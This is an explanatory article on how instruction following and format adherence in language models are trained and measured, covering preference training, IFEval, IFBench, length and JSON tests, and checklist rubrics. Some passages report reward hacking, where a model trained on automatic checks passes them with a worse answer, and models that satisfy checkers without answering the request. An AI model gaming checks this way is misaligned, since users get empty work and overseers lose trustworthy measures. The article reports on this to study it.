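# Measuring instruction and format adherence in aligned language models

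## Instructions, constraints and preferences: what is being measured

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a prompt asks, including meeting any conditions on the form of the answer. A user may want a summary of under a hundred words, a reply that avoids a certain word, or data in a layout that another program can read. Models acquire most of this ability late in training, when developers "align" them by tuning them to act on a user's intentions rather than merely continue a text. Researchers measure this ability in several ways, which do not always give the same result.

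In the invented prompt "Explain why leaves change colour in three sentences, without a list," the request is the task of explaining why leaves change colour. The constraints are the explicit rules about the answer, which here are that it must have three sentences and no list. Adherence means that an answer satisfies the constraints. Response quality means how well it serves the request, apart from those rules.

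### From a base model to an assistant

A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention a governor and a senator and adds an unrelated passage about internet gambling law. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI tuned from the same base, answers in two sentences and stops. Given the leaf prompt, a base model might just as well continue with another exam question.

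The usual remedy starts with supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. For InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained on some 13,000 prompts with demonstrations (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of them written by other models. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model what an answer looks like, but not which of two passable answers is better.

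Preference training supplies that information. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. They used the rankings to train a reward model, a language model modified to output a single number, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

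Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It takes pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the model before DPO training. Pairs that the model currently orders wrongly get more weight.

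Lambert associates preference training above all with style, and his examples show how much that style has changed. When asked how to sleep better, an early model gives one plain sentence of advice, while a recent one may produce headings, a numbered list and bullets. A model's default format is the form it uses when nobody has asked for one. If a model uses bullets by default, it has to depart from that format to satisfy the constraint "without a list".

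Checker-reward training replaces the reward model with a checker (many papers write "verifier"), a program that tests whether the model's output is correct. The model earns a reward only if its output passes. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Tülu 3* as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with the known one. For constraints on form, it might count sentences or search for a forbidden word. The method is now a standard part of training, and the recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes 14,000 synthetic prompts, each with two to six constraints that Python code can check. Recipes have also grown longer than the sequence above, and some developers now train a separate specialist for each skill before merging them into one model, but examples, preferences and checker results remain the main sources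 of feedback.

### Three meanings of one phrase

"Instruction following" can mean satisfying the constraints, answering the request, or producing the answer that people prefer, and published definitions differ on which. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) splits an instruction into a task description and a set of constraints, and counts a model as following the instruction if its output meets every constraint. Read literally, that definition ignores whether the output does the task described. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) requires the answer both to satisfy the constraints and to respond substantively to the request. It also observes that standard program-scored tests mainly measure whether the constraints are met.

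Three possible answers to the leaf prompt make the gap visible. Here is a good one:

> Leaves look green in summer because they are full of chlorophyll, the pigment that captures sunlight. In autumn the tree breaks down its chlorophyll, revealing yellow pigments that the green had hidden. Some trees, such as maples, also make a red pigment then.

Next, an empty one:

> Leaves change colour in autumn because the seasons change. The sight is beautiful in many parts of the world.

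And a bulleted one:

As days shorten, the tree breaks down its green chlorophyll and recovers the nutrients. Yellow carotenoids, present all summer, become visible. Maples and some other trees also produce red anthocyanins from sugar in the leaf, and the reds are strongest when days are sunny and nights are cool.

A checker for this prompt would split the text into sentences, count them, and look for lines that begin with a bullet or a number. The good answer and the empty answer both pass, so the result doesn't distinguish them. The bulleted answer fails both checks.

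A rubric is a written list of yes-or-no criteria that a person or a model applies to an answer. Suppose the rubric here has five criteria: three sentences, no list, mentions the loss of chlorophyll, accounts for yellow, accounts for red. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for model judges (language models that score answers or choose between them), describes the usual way to score a checklist of constraints, which is to mark each one 1 or 0 and take the average. The same method works for any list of criteria. The good answer scores 5 out of 5, the bulleted answer 3 and the empty answer 2. Without the three criteria about content, the rubric would give the same verdicts as the checker, so the ranking of the two flawed answers depends on which criteria the rubric's writer included.

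A voter sees two answers side by side and picks one without being given any criteria. Someone who typed "without a list" because they need a photo caption will choose the good answer. Someone skimming for detail may well choose the bulleted one despite its broken rules. Neither is likely to choose the empty answer.

| Answer | Checker | Rubric of five criteria | Voter who wants detail |
|---|---|---|---|
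| Good | passes | 5 of 5 | 1 place behind the bulleted answer |
| Empty | passes | 2 of 5 | last |
| Bulleted | fails | 3 of 5 | first |

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and record separately whether it attempted the right task and whether it satisfied the constraint in the instruction. Their main measure, though, was how often contractors preferred a model's answers to a baseline's.

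Later work has often grouped the different measures under one heading. In the evaluation suite for Tülu 3, "Instruction Following" covers both IFEval, a program-scored test of constraints, and AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares answers and the score is adjusted for length. The two can rank models in opposite orders. Lambert and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B Instruct scores higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o on IFEval (88.4 to 84.8) but lower on AlpacaEval 2 (38.5 to 65.0). The two scores also rose by different amounts when their own largest model went through the DPO stage of training, from 82.4 to 85.0 on IFEval and from 30.4 to 49.8 on AlpacaEval 2. The tests use different prompts and scales, so I would not read much into the relative size of those gains. The reversal between Llama and GPT-4o is harder to reconcile with the idea that both tests measure a single ability.

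### From preferences to scores

Votes come as pairs, and both training and ranking need a way to turn pairs into scores. Most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has a long history in ranking sports teams. It gives every competitor a strength β and sets

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the bulleted answer has strength 2 and the good answer has strength 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 voters in 100 will choose the bulleted answer. Strengths of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. If the strengths were equal, the prediction would be 50 in 100.

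When developers train a reward model, the competitors are answers and the strength is the score the reward model assigns. Each labelled pair contributes a loss of −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer), and training adjusts the scores to reduce this loss. With the numbers above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the bulleted answer and 1.31 if the labeller chose the good one. The label records which answer won but not why, so a labeller who liked the passage on anthocyanins and a labeller who liked the bold type leave identical records. DPO shares this property because it uses the same formula, with a score based on how much more probable the answer has become since the start of the stage.

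The same equation ranks chatbots, with whole models as the competitors. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a public website where a user types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes, from which they estimated one strength per model. The site, now called Arena, still works this way. A May 2026 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes extra terms in the Bradley–Terry fit, including one to correct for voters favouring the answer on the left. Its published code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, also has a style control extension that estimates strength with length and formatting held equal. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used the same loss function for scoring answers and ranking their chatbots. They reported the rankings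 on the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 100 points means that the stronger side wins 64% of the time.

The two uses differ, however, in how many comparisons each chatbot or answer gets. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that a chatbot in the arena plays over 26,000 matches on average in the data it cites. An answer in a reward model's training set typically appears in one. A single result cannot determine an answer's strength, so the reward model has to predict it from features of the text. If bulleted answers often won in the training pairs, bullets predict winning, and the reward model may give credit for them whatever the content.

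Sun and colleagues also spell out the usual interpretation's assumption that each answer has one true value for a given prompt, and that labellers disagree because each adds a personal deviation to it. This treatment of disagreement is convenient but not always natural. The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed about 73% of the time. Some of their disagreement was surely due to carelessness, but some may have resembled the difference between the caption writer and the skimmer, who want different things from the same prompt. A single score per answer cannot represent that difference.

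Instead of fitted strengths, many papers report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge, human or machine, prefers a model's answer. A win rate depends on the opponent. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

It also doesn't directly measure adherence. Suppose two chatbots receive only the leaf prompt, and one always gives the good answer while the other always gives the bulleted one. If voters behave as in the calculation above, the bulleted chatbot has a win rate of 73%, even though it never satisfies the constraints and the other chatbot always does.

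### What each kind of evidence can answer

Program-scored tests can check thousands of answers against constraints that code can decide, and they give the same verdict on every run. Checklist-scored tests also cover requirements that need a reader to judge, such as tone or whether an explanation mentions chlorophyll. Neither kind, by itself, shows whether a model met a constraint because of the instruction. A model that always writes three sentences will pass a three-sentence constraint even if it ignores the instruction. Tests that control for habit address this by asking for something the model would not have done anyway.

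Other designs test where the habits come from. In paired-answer experiments, researchers keep the content of two answers as similar as they can and vary the format, to find out whether a reward model or a model judge favours the bullets themselves. Training experiments show whether a model trained on a biased reward develops the matching habit, or whether rewarding a model for passing an automatic check leads to reward hacking, where the model passes the check with a worse answer.

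User votes show which answers people choose when they bring their own prompts, for whatever mix of reasons. Verdicts from model judges are a cheaper substitute, but they show only which answer a particular judge prefers under a particular set of instructions.

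## Tests scored by a program

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for program-scored tests with IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They argued that human raters are slow and expensive, and that a weak model judge can give misleading results. Both kinds of grader also lack an agreed standard for instructions such as "write with a funny tone". Zhou and colleagues therefore used only instructions like "write at least 25 sentences", which a short program can check the same way every time.

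### How IFEval works

IFEval covers 25 kinds of instruction, in nine groups:

| Group | Kinds | What a prompt might require |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | a given word three times, or not at all |
| Language | 1 | the whole answer in Hindi |
| Length | 4 | at least 400 words |
| Content markers | 2 | a postscript |
| Format | 6 | exactly four bullet points, or JSON |
| Combination | 2 | two different answers with six asterisks between them |
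| Letter case | 3 | no capital letters |
| Start and end | 2 | a set closing phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | no commas |

Many of the instructions have a blank to fill in, such as the number of words or the word to avoid. Each kind of instruction has its own checker, written in Python. The check for "no commas" only has to search for one character. Counting sentences is harder to program, because a full stop can also mark an abbreviation.

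Zhou and colleagues made prompts by adding one to three randomly chosen instructions to simple requests such as "write an essay". They used a language model to remove illogical combinations, had a model reword the remaining prompts, and then checked and edited each one by hand. The final set has 541 prompts. According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), 56.4% of them carry one instruction, 33.1% two and 10.5% three, which makes about 834 instructions in all.

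### Four scores from one set of answers

Researchers can count passes by instruction or by prompt. Let s_ij be 1 if the answer to prompt i satisfies its j-th instruction and 0 if it does not. Let m_i be the number of instructions in prompt i, and N the number of prompts. Then

instruction-level accuracy = (Σ_i Σ_j s_ij) / (Σ_i m_i)

prompt-level accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i Π_j s_ij

The product Π_j s_ij equals 1 only if answer i satisfies every instruction in its prompt. Suppose three prompts contain one, two and three instructions, and a model's answers satisfy one, one and three of them, respectively. The model has satisfied five of the six instructions, so its instruction-level accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Only the first and third answers satisfy every instruction, and the second gets no partial credit, so the prompt-level accuracy is 2/3, or 67%.

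Each of these measures comes in a strict and a loose form. Strict scoring runs the check on the answer exactly as the model wrote it. This can fail an answer for trivial reasons. If a prompt demands the ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the second sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type break the match. Loose scoring therefore also tries edited versions of the answer. The possible edits are to remove bold and italic markers, to delete the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and to delete the last line. Each edit can be on or off, which gives eight versions including the original:

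loose(answer, instruction) = 1 if at least one of the eight versions passes the check, and 0 otherwise.

Loose scoring can also pass an answer that breaks the instruction. A 104-word answer to a prompt with a 100-word limit fails the strict check. But if its first line is a five-word greeting, one of the eight versions drops that line and has 99 words, so the answer passes the loose check. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

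In November 2023, GPT-4's prompt-level accuracy on IFEval was 76.9% under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. Its instruction-level accuracy was 83.6% and 85.4%, respectively. The same set of answers can therefore produce scores more than eight points apart, so an IFEval score is ambiguous unless its type is given. Most of the gap between the two levels arises because a prompt with more instructions gives the model more chances to fail. If GPT-4 had failed each instruction independently at its average rate, its strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval's mix of prompts would have been 76.4%, close to the 76.9% that Zhou and colleagues observed.

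### New constraints: IFBench

IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction are public, and developers soon began to train for them. Nvidia's report on Nemotron-4 340B, for example, describes making training prompts from IFEval's list. A high score might therefore reflect practice on those 25 kinds rather than a general skill at following instructions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test for this, with 58 new constraints on 300 prompts.

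The researchers collected some of the constraints from people who use language models and wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying, keeping only those that a Python function could easily check. One constraint requires a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and another requires every N-th word to be in French. The requests come from conversations withheld from the release of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Human annotators checked that each constraint made sense with its request. As in IFEval, a program gives strict and loose scores.

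Scores fell sharply on the new constraints:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 82.4 | 28.9 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 74.7 | 31.3 | 43.4 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 16.7 | 45.0 |

The "8B" in a model's name means it has eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models also struggled. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

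Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning that they learned its particular constraints without learning to follow constraints in general. The drop in scores from IFEval to IFBench does not establish this by itself, because the team also set out to include difficult constraints in IFBench. A version of Tülu 3 passed only 7.0% of the checks in IFBench's "words" category, and constraints on individual words may be hard for a language model even when they are familiar.

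A smaller experiment in the same paper better separates familiarity from difficulty. The researchers trained copies of Tülu 3 on the kinds of constraint used in IFEval, but varied the range of numbers in them. For example, one copy was trained on sentence limits between 20 and 40, while the test used limits between 1 and 20. That copy consistently scored lower on IFEval than copies whose training range included the test's. All the copies took the same test, so its difficulty cannot explain the difference. Some of what models learn about a constraint evidently stays tied to the examples they were trained on, but it is unclear how much of the fall from 82.4 to 28.9 this explains.

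### Which test still separates models

IFEval no longer distinguishes the best models from one another. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 95.9% for GPT-5. On a subset of 321 prompts, *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports loose prompt-level scores of 96.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, 95.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 95.0% for GPT-5. Even very small models now do well. LFM2.5-1.2B, which has 1.2 billion parameters, has a strict prompt-level score of 83.4% in *DIAL* (2026), higher than GPT-4's score in 2023. Some of the remaining failures may come from flaws in the test, since Dong and colleagues found flawed or ambiguous prompts among the original 541 and corrected them before running their experiments.

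Scores on IFBench still vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that runs the same tests on many models, publishes current results on its page *IFBench Benchmark*. In late November 2026, the page listed xAI's Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9%. The top score had hardly changed since May, when the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) reported Artificial Analysis's score of 82.9% for Grok 4.20, then the leader. In the same set of results, three Gemini models scored 77% to 78%, GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, and Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored between 54.3% and 58.6%.

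These results do not follow general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but about 20 points behind it on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis argues that this is because developers train heavily for coding and tool use, which rarely improves precise instruction following as a by-product.

Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Many models would write a usable recipe and break the rule. A checker records a failure whether the model could not follow the rule or gave more weight to writing a usable recipe, so a 20-point gap between two model families could come from a difference in ability or in priorities.

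### Length

IFEval mostly sets upper or lower limits on length, or asks for "around" a certain number of words. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes exact targets and a much wider range of lengths. It combines each of 360 tasks in English and Chinese with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and three forms of instruction: "equal to", "at most" and "at least". This gives 10,800 prompts.

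Almost nobody hits an exact word count, so for "equal to" a pass-or-fail check would say little. Zhang and colleagues instead measure the length deviation,

LD = (actual length − requested length) / requested length,

and turn it into a score from 0 to 100:

LS = 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the answer is too short, and 100 × e^(−2 × LD) otherwise.

An answer that is 20% too short scores 37, while one that is 20% too long scores 67. The researchers penalized long answers less because a user can cut surplus text. This reasoning is sensible for an essay but doubtful for a form with a character limit. The choice also affects how models that write too little rank against models that write too much.

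Of the 26 models in the study, 23 scored below 60 on "equal to". The models did far better on "at most", where 19 scored above 90. GPT-4o scored 49.1 on "equal to", 72.6 on "at least" and 97.0 on "at most". The last figure is weak evidence of length control, since a very short answer satisfies almost any upper limit.

Part of the difficulty seems to be counting, since Zhang and colleagues found that models could not accurately tell how many words they had produced. The best score on "equal to" was 75.4, from OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, which generates intermediate working before its answer. The researchers observed that some reasoning models adjust the length during that working. However, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 47.7, lower than the 54.3 of DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current systems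 may score differently.

### JSON, schemas and constrained decoding

When another program reads a model's output, a missing bracket can stop the whole process. Developers often ask for JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields inside braces. IFEval's one JSON instruction requires only that the output be JSON. Real applications usually also supply a JSON schema, which lists the fields a document must have and what each may contain. For example, a schema might require a field "age" that holds a whole number.

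Developers can use constrained decoding to enforce a schema without relying on the model to follow instructions. A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one according to those probabilities. In constrained decoding, before each pick, a second program called the grammar engine reads the schema and the text so far, works out which tokens could still lead to a valid document, and sets the probability of all others to zero. The model then picks from the remaining tokens. For example, if the schema requires a number for age, the model can pick a digit after `"age":` but not a letter.

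If the engine works correctly and the output isn't cut off, the file must fit the schema, even if the schema in the prompt had no effect on the model. A valid file is therefore no evidence that the model followed the prompt, and a test of the model's own adherence has to run with the engine switched off.

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, ran both kinds of test on schemas from a collection of about 10,000, most of them from public code on GitHub. They used a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, first alone and then with several engines, of which Guidance did best overall. They also tested the built-in schema service of OpenAI, which uses OpenAI's own models. The table gives the share of all schemas for which each system produced a valid file:

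| Schemas | Llama alone | Llama with Guidance | OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 89% |
| GitHub, easy | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| GitHub, medium | 38% | 69% | 12% |
| GitHub, hard | 13% | 41% | 9% |

OpenAI's figures are low because its service rejects many schemas. It accepted only 9% of the hard ones, and every file it produced for those was valid. Geng and colleagues measure this with a compliance rate, the number of schemas with valid output divided by the number the engine accepted, which doesn't account for the schemas an engine rejected. Some other engines accept schemas they don't fully enforce. XGrammar rejected few schemas outright, but in 38 of the 45 categories of an official test suite it allowed at least one file that broke the schema.

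These engines have had nearly two years to improve, but they still have limits. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on real schemas, using their native schema modes. The providers rejected 245 requests, more than half because the schema was too large or would not compile.

Even a perfect constrained decoding engine guarantees only that the output has the right format. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write 89,000 in a format that forbids commas. The engine blocks the comma, the model writes 890000 instead, and the file is valid but the number is ten times too large. In practice, however, Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate with constrained decoding on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It answered 80.1% correctly without constrained decoding and 83.8% with the Guidance engine.

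Valid JSON often contains wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tests models on extracting facts into JSON from text, images and audio. Nearly all the models produced valid JSON, but the best one filled in only 83.0% of values correctly from text, 67.2% from images and 23.7% from audio. A program can score these values too, but only because the benchmark includes the right answers.

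### FormatBench: form and content as separate scores

FormatBench, from Yao, Huang and colleagues (2024) in *REFF*, applies the same separation to a wider range of work. It has 24,483 test items across ten tasks, and each task has its own checker. One task is to divide subtitles into lines of at most 42 characters and blocks of at most two lines. Another is to translate a text using prescribed terms, such as "rash" for the German "Exanthem". A third is to write code in a specialised language, and a compiler checks whether the code is well formed.

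The format score, which Yao and colleagues call the format faithfulness rate, is the share of items whose answers pass the checker. They score content separately, with a measure suited to the task. Of the models they tried, all of which are now old, GPT-3.5 had the best average format score, 63.8%.

The coding task shows why the second score is useful. Falcon-7B-Instruct, the worst model on average, wrote code that compiled 54.5% of the time, against 5.5% for GPT-3.5. A trivial program can compile when an ambitious attempt at the right program fails because of one error. Yao and colleagues found that format and quality usually rise together but sometimes trade off, and that models can produce well-formatted text irrelevant to the task.

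### The same constraint in other words

A model that understands a constraint should satisfy it however a user phrases it. To test this, Dong and colleagues gave each of IFEval's 541 prompts nine variants, which they call cousin prompts. Three reword the original. Three add a further instruction that does not conflict with the first and that the program ignores in scoring. The last three change the details, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", or set a different task with the same type of constraint. The measure is

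reliable@k = 1 if the model passes all k versions of a prompt, and 0 otherwise,

averaged over the test cases. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts. It passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, and all ten versions in 78.4%. Extra instructions did more damage than rewording: the original and its three variants with an added instruction all passed in 86.5% of cases. Weaker models lost far more. The score of Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.0% on the originals to 22.2% on all ten, a relative drop of 61.8%.

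A score that requires ten passes will be lower than one that requires a single pass, so these drops overstate the average loss from changing the wording. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten 66% of the time. The actual figure is higher, so its failures cluster in certain test cases. Reliable@10 is still the more relevant number for a company that needs an instruction to work for thousands of users who phrase it differently. It also changes some rankings. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models on plain IFEval and 7th on reliable@10.

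Small changes to a prompt can also affect whether a model follows a constraint. In a pilot with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues varied the word limit in 48 prompts in steps of ten. Raising the limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" words turned many passes into failures, even though it made the constraint easier. Context unrelated to the constraint can have a similar effect. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* reports that asking a model to answer in a particular role lowered adherence to some kinds of constraint more than others.

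Changing the language usually costs more than changing the phrasing. Jayakumar and colleagues translated IFEval's prompts into 14 Indic languages and compared loose prompt-level accuracy on 321 prompts that native speakers had approved in every language:

| Model | English | Average of 14 Indic languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 76.1 |
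| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 38.2 |

English scores hide large differences in other languages. Llama 3.1 8B is 14 points behind Gemini 3 Pro in English and 52 points behind it in the Indic languages. Among those languages, its score ranges from 53.6% in Hindi to 28.0% in Odia.

Part of the gap comes from translation, because some constraints do not work in every language. Indic scripts have no capital letters, so the researchers had to add "Respond in English" to prompts about capitals. Starting a response with a required word may be ungrammatical in a language with a different word order. An earlier multilingual test, Marco-Bench-MIF, found that machine-translated prompts understate accuracy by 7% to 22% compared with prompts adapted to the language.

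Jayakumar and colleagues therefore also generated prompts from original Indic texts, using six kinds of constraint that translate badly. GPT-5 averaged 75.9% on these prompts and Gemini 3 Pro 62.6%, whereas Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the translated set. The two sets differ in topic and difficulty, so their scores are not comparable, but the reversal is a reason not to read much into a lead of one or two points on either set.

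### The limits of a pass

Anyone with the model's answers and the scoring code can reproduce the score exactly, which is the main strength of these tests. If two groups get different results for the same model, they can find the answer and the function where the results differ. A pass also has a precise meaning, for example, that the text has no commas or has at least 400 words. Developers whose software rejects malformed files need to know whether a model's output meets such exact requirements.

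A model can pass a check without following the instruction, as with the model that always writes three sentences. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The paper's sample answer is a single line with a name, a place and a year, so a model is unlikely to exceed the limit. *DIAL* estimated how often models pass this way by removing the instructions from IFEval's prompts and running the checks anyway. Six models with 1.2 to 14 billion parameters still passed between 8.5% and 10.0% of the prompts. That is a modest share of a score above 70%, but the estimate comes from small models and IFEval's particular mix of rules. Tests that control for models' habits, such as Inverse IFEval, address the problem directly.

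The function for the ice rink prompt only counts words. It would still pass the answer if it named the wrong inventor, and it would also pass an empty answer. IFEval and IFBench don't score content, so a model could in principle reach 100% on either without answering any of the requests.

Tests of this kind are also limited to constraints that code can check. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints in real use have no easily checkable answer and that their own can seem contrived. Few people want every fifth word in French. It is more common to want an explanation that a ten-year-old can follow, or a complaint that is firm without being rude, and somebody has to read the answer to judge whether it succeeds.

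## Tests scored by a reader with a checklist

The simplest way to have a reader score an answer is to ask for one overall mark. Each reader must then decide how much each requirement counts, so an answer with the right tone but the wrong layout might get 4 out of 5 from one reader and 2 from another. A checklist leaves readers less to decide because it splits the instruction into separate yes-or-no questions.

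Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, measured how much a checklist improves agreement between scorers. Three experts scored five models' answers to 50 instructions, first with a mark from 1 to 5 and then with yes-or-no questions. The researchers used each set of scores to decide which of two models had done better on an instruction, and checked how often the experts agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts reached 0.28 with marks and 0.53 with questions. Some of the gain may come from practice, since the experts always answered the questions second.

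The same study shows why most published tests now use a model judge as the reader. The experts' work would have cost about $1,416. GPT-4 answered the questions for $19 and matched the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time, while crowd workers cost $188 and matched it 84% of the time.

### One instruction as seven questions

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, give an example from a conversation about hiking in the Ozarks, a highland region of the United States. The user wants a list of hikes in a particular layout, with two earlier suggestions replaced. Experts split the instruction into seven questions and answered them for one model's reply:

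| Question | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Are there five to eight hikes in the Ozarks? | Yes, eight |
| Does each section have the trail's name as a bold, italic and underlined header? | No, only bold |
| Do one to three short paragraphs follow each header? | Yes |
| Do the hikes run from shortest to longest by time? | Yes |
| Does each section end with the time? | Yes |
| Do the times have the form "Xhrs Xmins"? | Yes |
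| Have new trails replaced the two named ones? | Yes |

InfoBench reports the share of questions answered "yes", which here would be 6/7, or 86%. AdvancedIF gives credit only if a reply meets every criterion, so this one would score 0. The two methods correspond to instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy on IFEval, respectively.

A program could check the format of the times but would have more trouble deciding whether a trail is in the Ozarks. None of the seven questions concerns whether the hikes are worth doing or the times are right, and He and colleagues avoided prompts that overlap with tests of factual knowledge. Other rubrics do include questions about quality, such as one in InfoBench about whether a summary captures the key points of some hotel reviews.

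InfoBench has 2,250 questions for 500 instructions. Among the six models of late 2023, GPT-4 Turbo scored highest with 89.4%, and Vicuna 13B lowest with 78.4%. All six did best on content and style, and worst on numbers and rules about language.

### Adding constraints and conditions

In *FollowBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how adherence changes as constraints are added to a simple request one at a time, up to five. For example, they asked how US states got their names, then added a request for the style of Shakespeare, and then one for humour. A program scored the tasks with fixed answers, and GPT-4 scored the open-ended ones.

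GPT-4 was also the best of the 13 models tested. It passed 84.7% of the instructions with one constraint and satisfied every constraint in 61.9% of those with five. If it had failed each constraint independently at its single-constraint rate, the second figure would have been 44%.

Jiang and colleagues also estimated that GPT-4 can follow at most about three constraints, based on the number of levels it passed in a row. This limit does not seem firm. After GPT-4 failed at one level, it failed at the later levels only 42% of the time, and its score rose from 70.8% with three constraints to 73.9% with four.

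Instructions can also contain steps and conditions. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduced ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions that combine constraints in these ways. One example requires the model to describe a painting in English if the painting shows an animal, and in Chinese otherwise. The painting is the Mona Lisa, so the description should be in Chinese.

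A plain average over the rubric could still give an English description credit for being clear and accurate. Wen and colleagues therefore account for which questions depend on others when they combine the verdicts. They also rewrote conditions to make each branch correct equally often, so a model gains nothing by always choosing the first.

The models of 2024 had significant weaknesses in following these instructions. How much that matters depends on the user. Wen and colleagues looked at 600 instructions from a chat service and found that businesses and researchers wrote instructions with conditions and nested structures, while ordinary users wrote simpler ones.

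### Documents with a prescribed layout

Many professions have their own document formats, such as a discharge summary in a hospital or a bill of materials in a factory. *FoFo* (Xia, Xing and colleagues, 2024) covers 248 formats from ten fields with 494 detailed prompts, which GPT-4 wrote and human experts checked. One prompt describes a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure and asks for a prescription with the medications in a table, the lifestyle advice in bullet points, and the laboratory tests in a separate section. GPT-4 judges only the format, not the content, and an answer fails if it misses one requirement.

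Two models that did equally well in general chat could differ widely on FoFo. OpenChat V3.2 and WizardLM 13B V1.2 both scored about 89% on AlpacaEval, but OpenChat scored 31.2% on FoFo and WizardLM scored 63.5%. Xia and colleagues conclude that following formats is independent of the abilities that chat tests measure. This is too strong, because among the models they list with scores on both FoFo and MT-Bench, another chat test, the same three rank highest on both.

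*FMBench* (Wang, Zhou and Ding, 2026) tests formatting in Markdown, the notation in which asterisks mark bold type and hash signs mark headings. Chat assistants use it for most of their formatting. The test set has 300 documents. For each one, the model receives the document and a description of the required structure, and must reformat the document without changing its content or order. The paper calls this adaptive formatting, but the prompt specifies the structure, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can choose sensibly between a table and plain prose by itself.

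FMBench uses a program instead of a rubric to compare the meaning of the model's output with that of a reference document. For the structure score, a language model first summarises both documents, and the program compares the summaries. A summary may omit errors such as a broken list or a heading at the wrong level, so a high structure score is weak evidence that the Markdown is correct.

### Rubrics written by experts

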